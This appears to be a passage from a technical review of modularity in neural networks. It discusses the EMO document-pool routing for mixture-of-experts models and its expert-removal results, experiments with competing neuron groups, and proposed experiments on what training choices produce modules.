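
### EMO: one pool of experts per document

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed the routing so that groups of experts could work on their own. Their idea is that all the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject and should therefore share a pool of experts. Training proceeds as follows for each document:

1. Average the router's probabilities over all the tokens.
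2. Take the d experts with the highest averages as the document's pool.
3. Set the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescale the rest.
4. Let each token choose its k experts from the pool.

Suppose a document has two tokens, the pool has two experts and each token uses one:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second token | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
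| Average | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

Experts 1 and 3 form the pool. The second token would have used expert 4, but now has to use expert 3. Nobody labels the documents by subject, so any grouping of experts by subject has to come from the text.

Balancing within micro-batches would work against the pools, because it pushes each document's tokens towards all the experts. Wang and colleagues found that it made training unstable, so they balanced over many documents instead. They also chose a new pool size at random for each document, because a model trained with one fixed size worked poorly with other sizes.

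They trained EMO and a standard model of the same design on a trillion tokens. Each had 14 billion parameters, of which a billion were active for each token, and 128 experts. They then chose the experts most relevant to a subject, removed the rest and tested the model on that subject:

| Experts kept | Points lost by EMO | Points lost by the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 | about 10 |
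| 12.5% | about 3 | about 15 |

The standard model apparently also used global balancing. If so, removing the pressure against subject groups is not enough to make those groups independent, even if it makes experts more specialised. Tokens with similar routing in the standard model shared grammatical features, such as being prepositions or definite articles, whereas those in EMO shared topics such as health or US politics.

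Wang and colleagues say that the full EMO model matches the standard one, but it scored slightly lower on four of five sets of tests:

| | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

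These models are small by current standards, and the performance loss could grow or shrink with size. The average losses above also leave out a mixed category of general questions. In a smaller test on that category, reduced versions of EMO did worse than models trained from scratch at the reduced size, as expected if each group of experts covers only part of what the full model learned.

The results show that a small group of experts is enough to handle a subject, but not that the group is necessary. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off the experts for biomedical knowledge when there is a risk of misuse, which would work only if the remaining experts could not replace them. EMO's groups also share attention layers and one expert that is always active, so they are not complete models on their own.

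Modules can also appear late in training. Wang and colleagues introduced document pools to the standard model only for a final 50 billion tokens. Keeping only 25% of the experts then lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for EMO. A short final stage can therefore give modules much of the independence they lack under the standard recipe.

### Competition without a router

Rossigneux and Haroun trained image classifiers with competing groups of neurons, which resemble experts without a router. Two extra terms in the loss replace the router and the balancing loss. With four groups, this worked about as well as a trained router. With 16 groups, accuracy stayed at 56.8% with competition but fell to 51.0% with the router.

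One of their control experiments, which kept the extra loss but left every group active during training, is especially relevant to dense transformers. The groups still specialised in different categories, but they did not work reliably alone because each depended on the others. Parts of a network can therefore specialise without becoming independent, and training with only some parts active may be necessary to get both.

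Competition also worked better in later layers than in early ones. In one run per layer, it lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 57.2% in the first of three layers but did not lower it in the other two. EMO's subject groups were also clearer in later layers. Early layers probably compute features that many subjects need, so separating them wastes work.

These experiments support the idea that competition is a cause of modules, but they do not show that ordinary training creates such competition. A dense language model has no routing loss, and its neurons can activate without competing with one another.

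### Two verdicts on the recipe

On one view, nothing in standard training rewards modules. Qian and colleagues write that standard methods tend not to find modular solutions even when the task is modular. The loss does not penalise connections or activity, weight decay penalises separate and rotated channels equally, and some balancing methods discourage the formation of expert groups specialised by subject. Wang and colleagues' results support this view. When they kept only a quarter of the standard model's experts, its performance fell by 10 points, so its abilities clearly depended on experts outside any small group.

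On the other view, varied data and limited capacity indirectly favour modules. Han and colleagues compare the separate neurons for language and reasoning in language models with wings, which evolved independently in birds and bats as a solution to the same problem, flight. If evolution and gradient descent both separate language from reasoning, the separation is probably useful in itself. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so some of their likeness to human brains could come from the text rather than from solving the same problem independently.

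The two views are partly about different things. Han and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, measured whether different tasks depend most on different neurons. Wang and colleagues measured whether a part of the model can still do its job after most of the other parts are removed. This is a much harder test, and a standard model can do badly on it while doing well on the first.

### Experiments that would decide

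Researchers could test the indirect reward by training models of several sizes on the same amount of text, drawn from one, two, four or eight subjects. If variety and limited capacity produce modules, separation should increase with the number of subjects and decrease as the model grows. If separation stays the same, something else must be responsible. Repeating the runs without weight decay would test whether weight decay is responsible, which is the most obvious alternative.

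Testing the optimiser's effect requires a separate comparison between identical models trained with Adam and with Muon until they predict equally well. Random rotations would show whether Adam makes single units more meaningful, and ablating subspaces as well as units would show whether it also makes functions more separate. If Adam changes only how meaningful single units are, the optimiser affects where modules are visible but not whether they exist.

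Another experiment could keep the text the same and change its order. One model would see a shuffled mixture, another would spend long periods on each subject, and a third would do the same with some replay of earlier subjects. The experiment would also test Kashtan and Alon's theory if it compared subjects that recombine the same skills to subjects that have little in common.

For mixtures of experts, researchers could train models with and without document pools under both global and micro-batch balancing, then remove each subject's experts and test every subject. A double dissociation in the models without pools would show that standard routing can produce modules by itself. Researchers could start with the setup in *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), which needs little compute because the models are small. It uses text with clearly distinct domains because specialisation is hard to measure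 when the domains in the training data are unknown.
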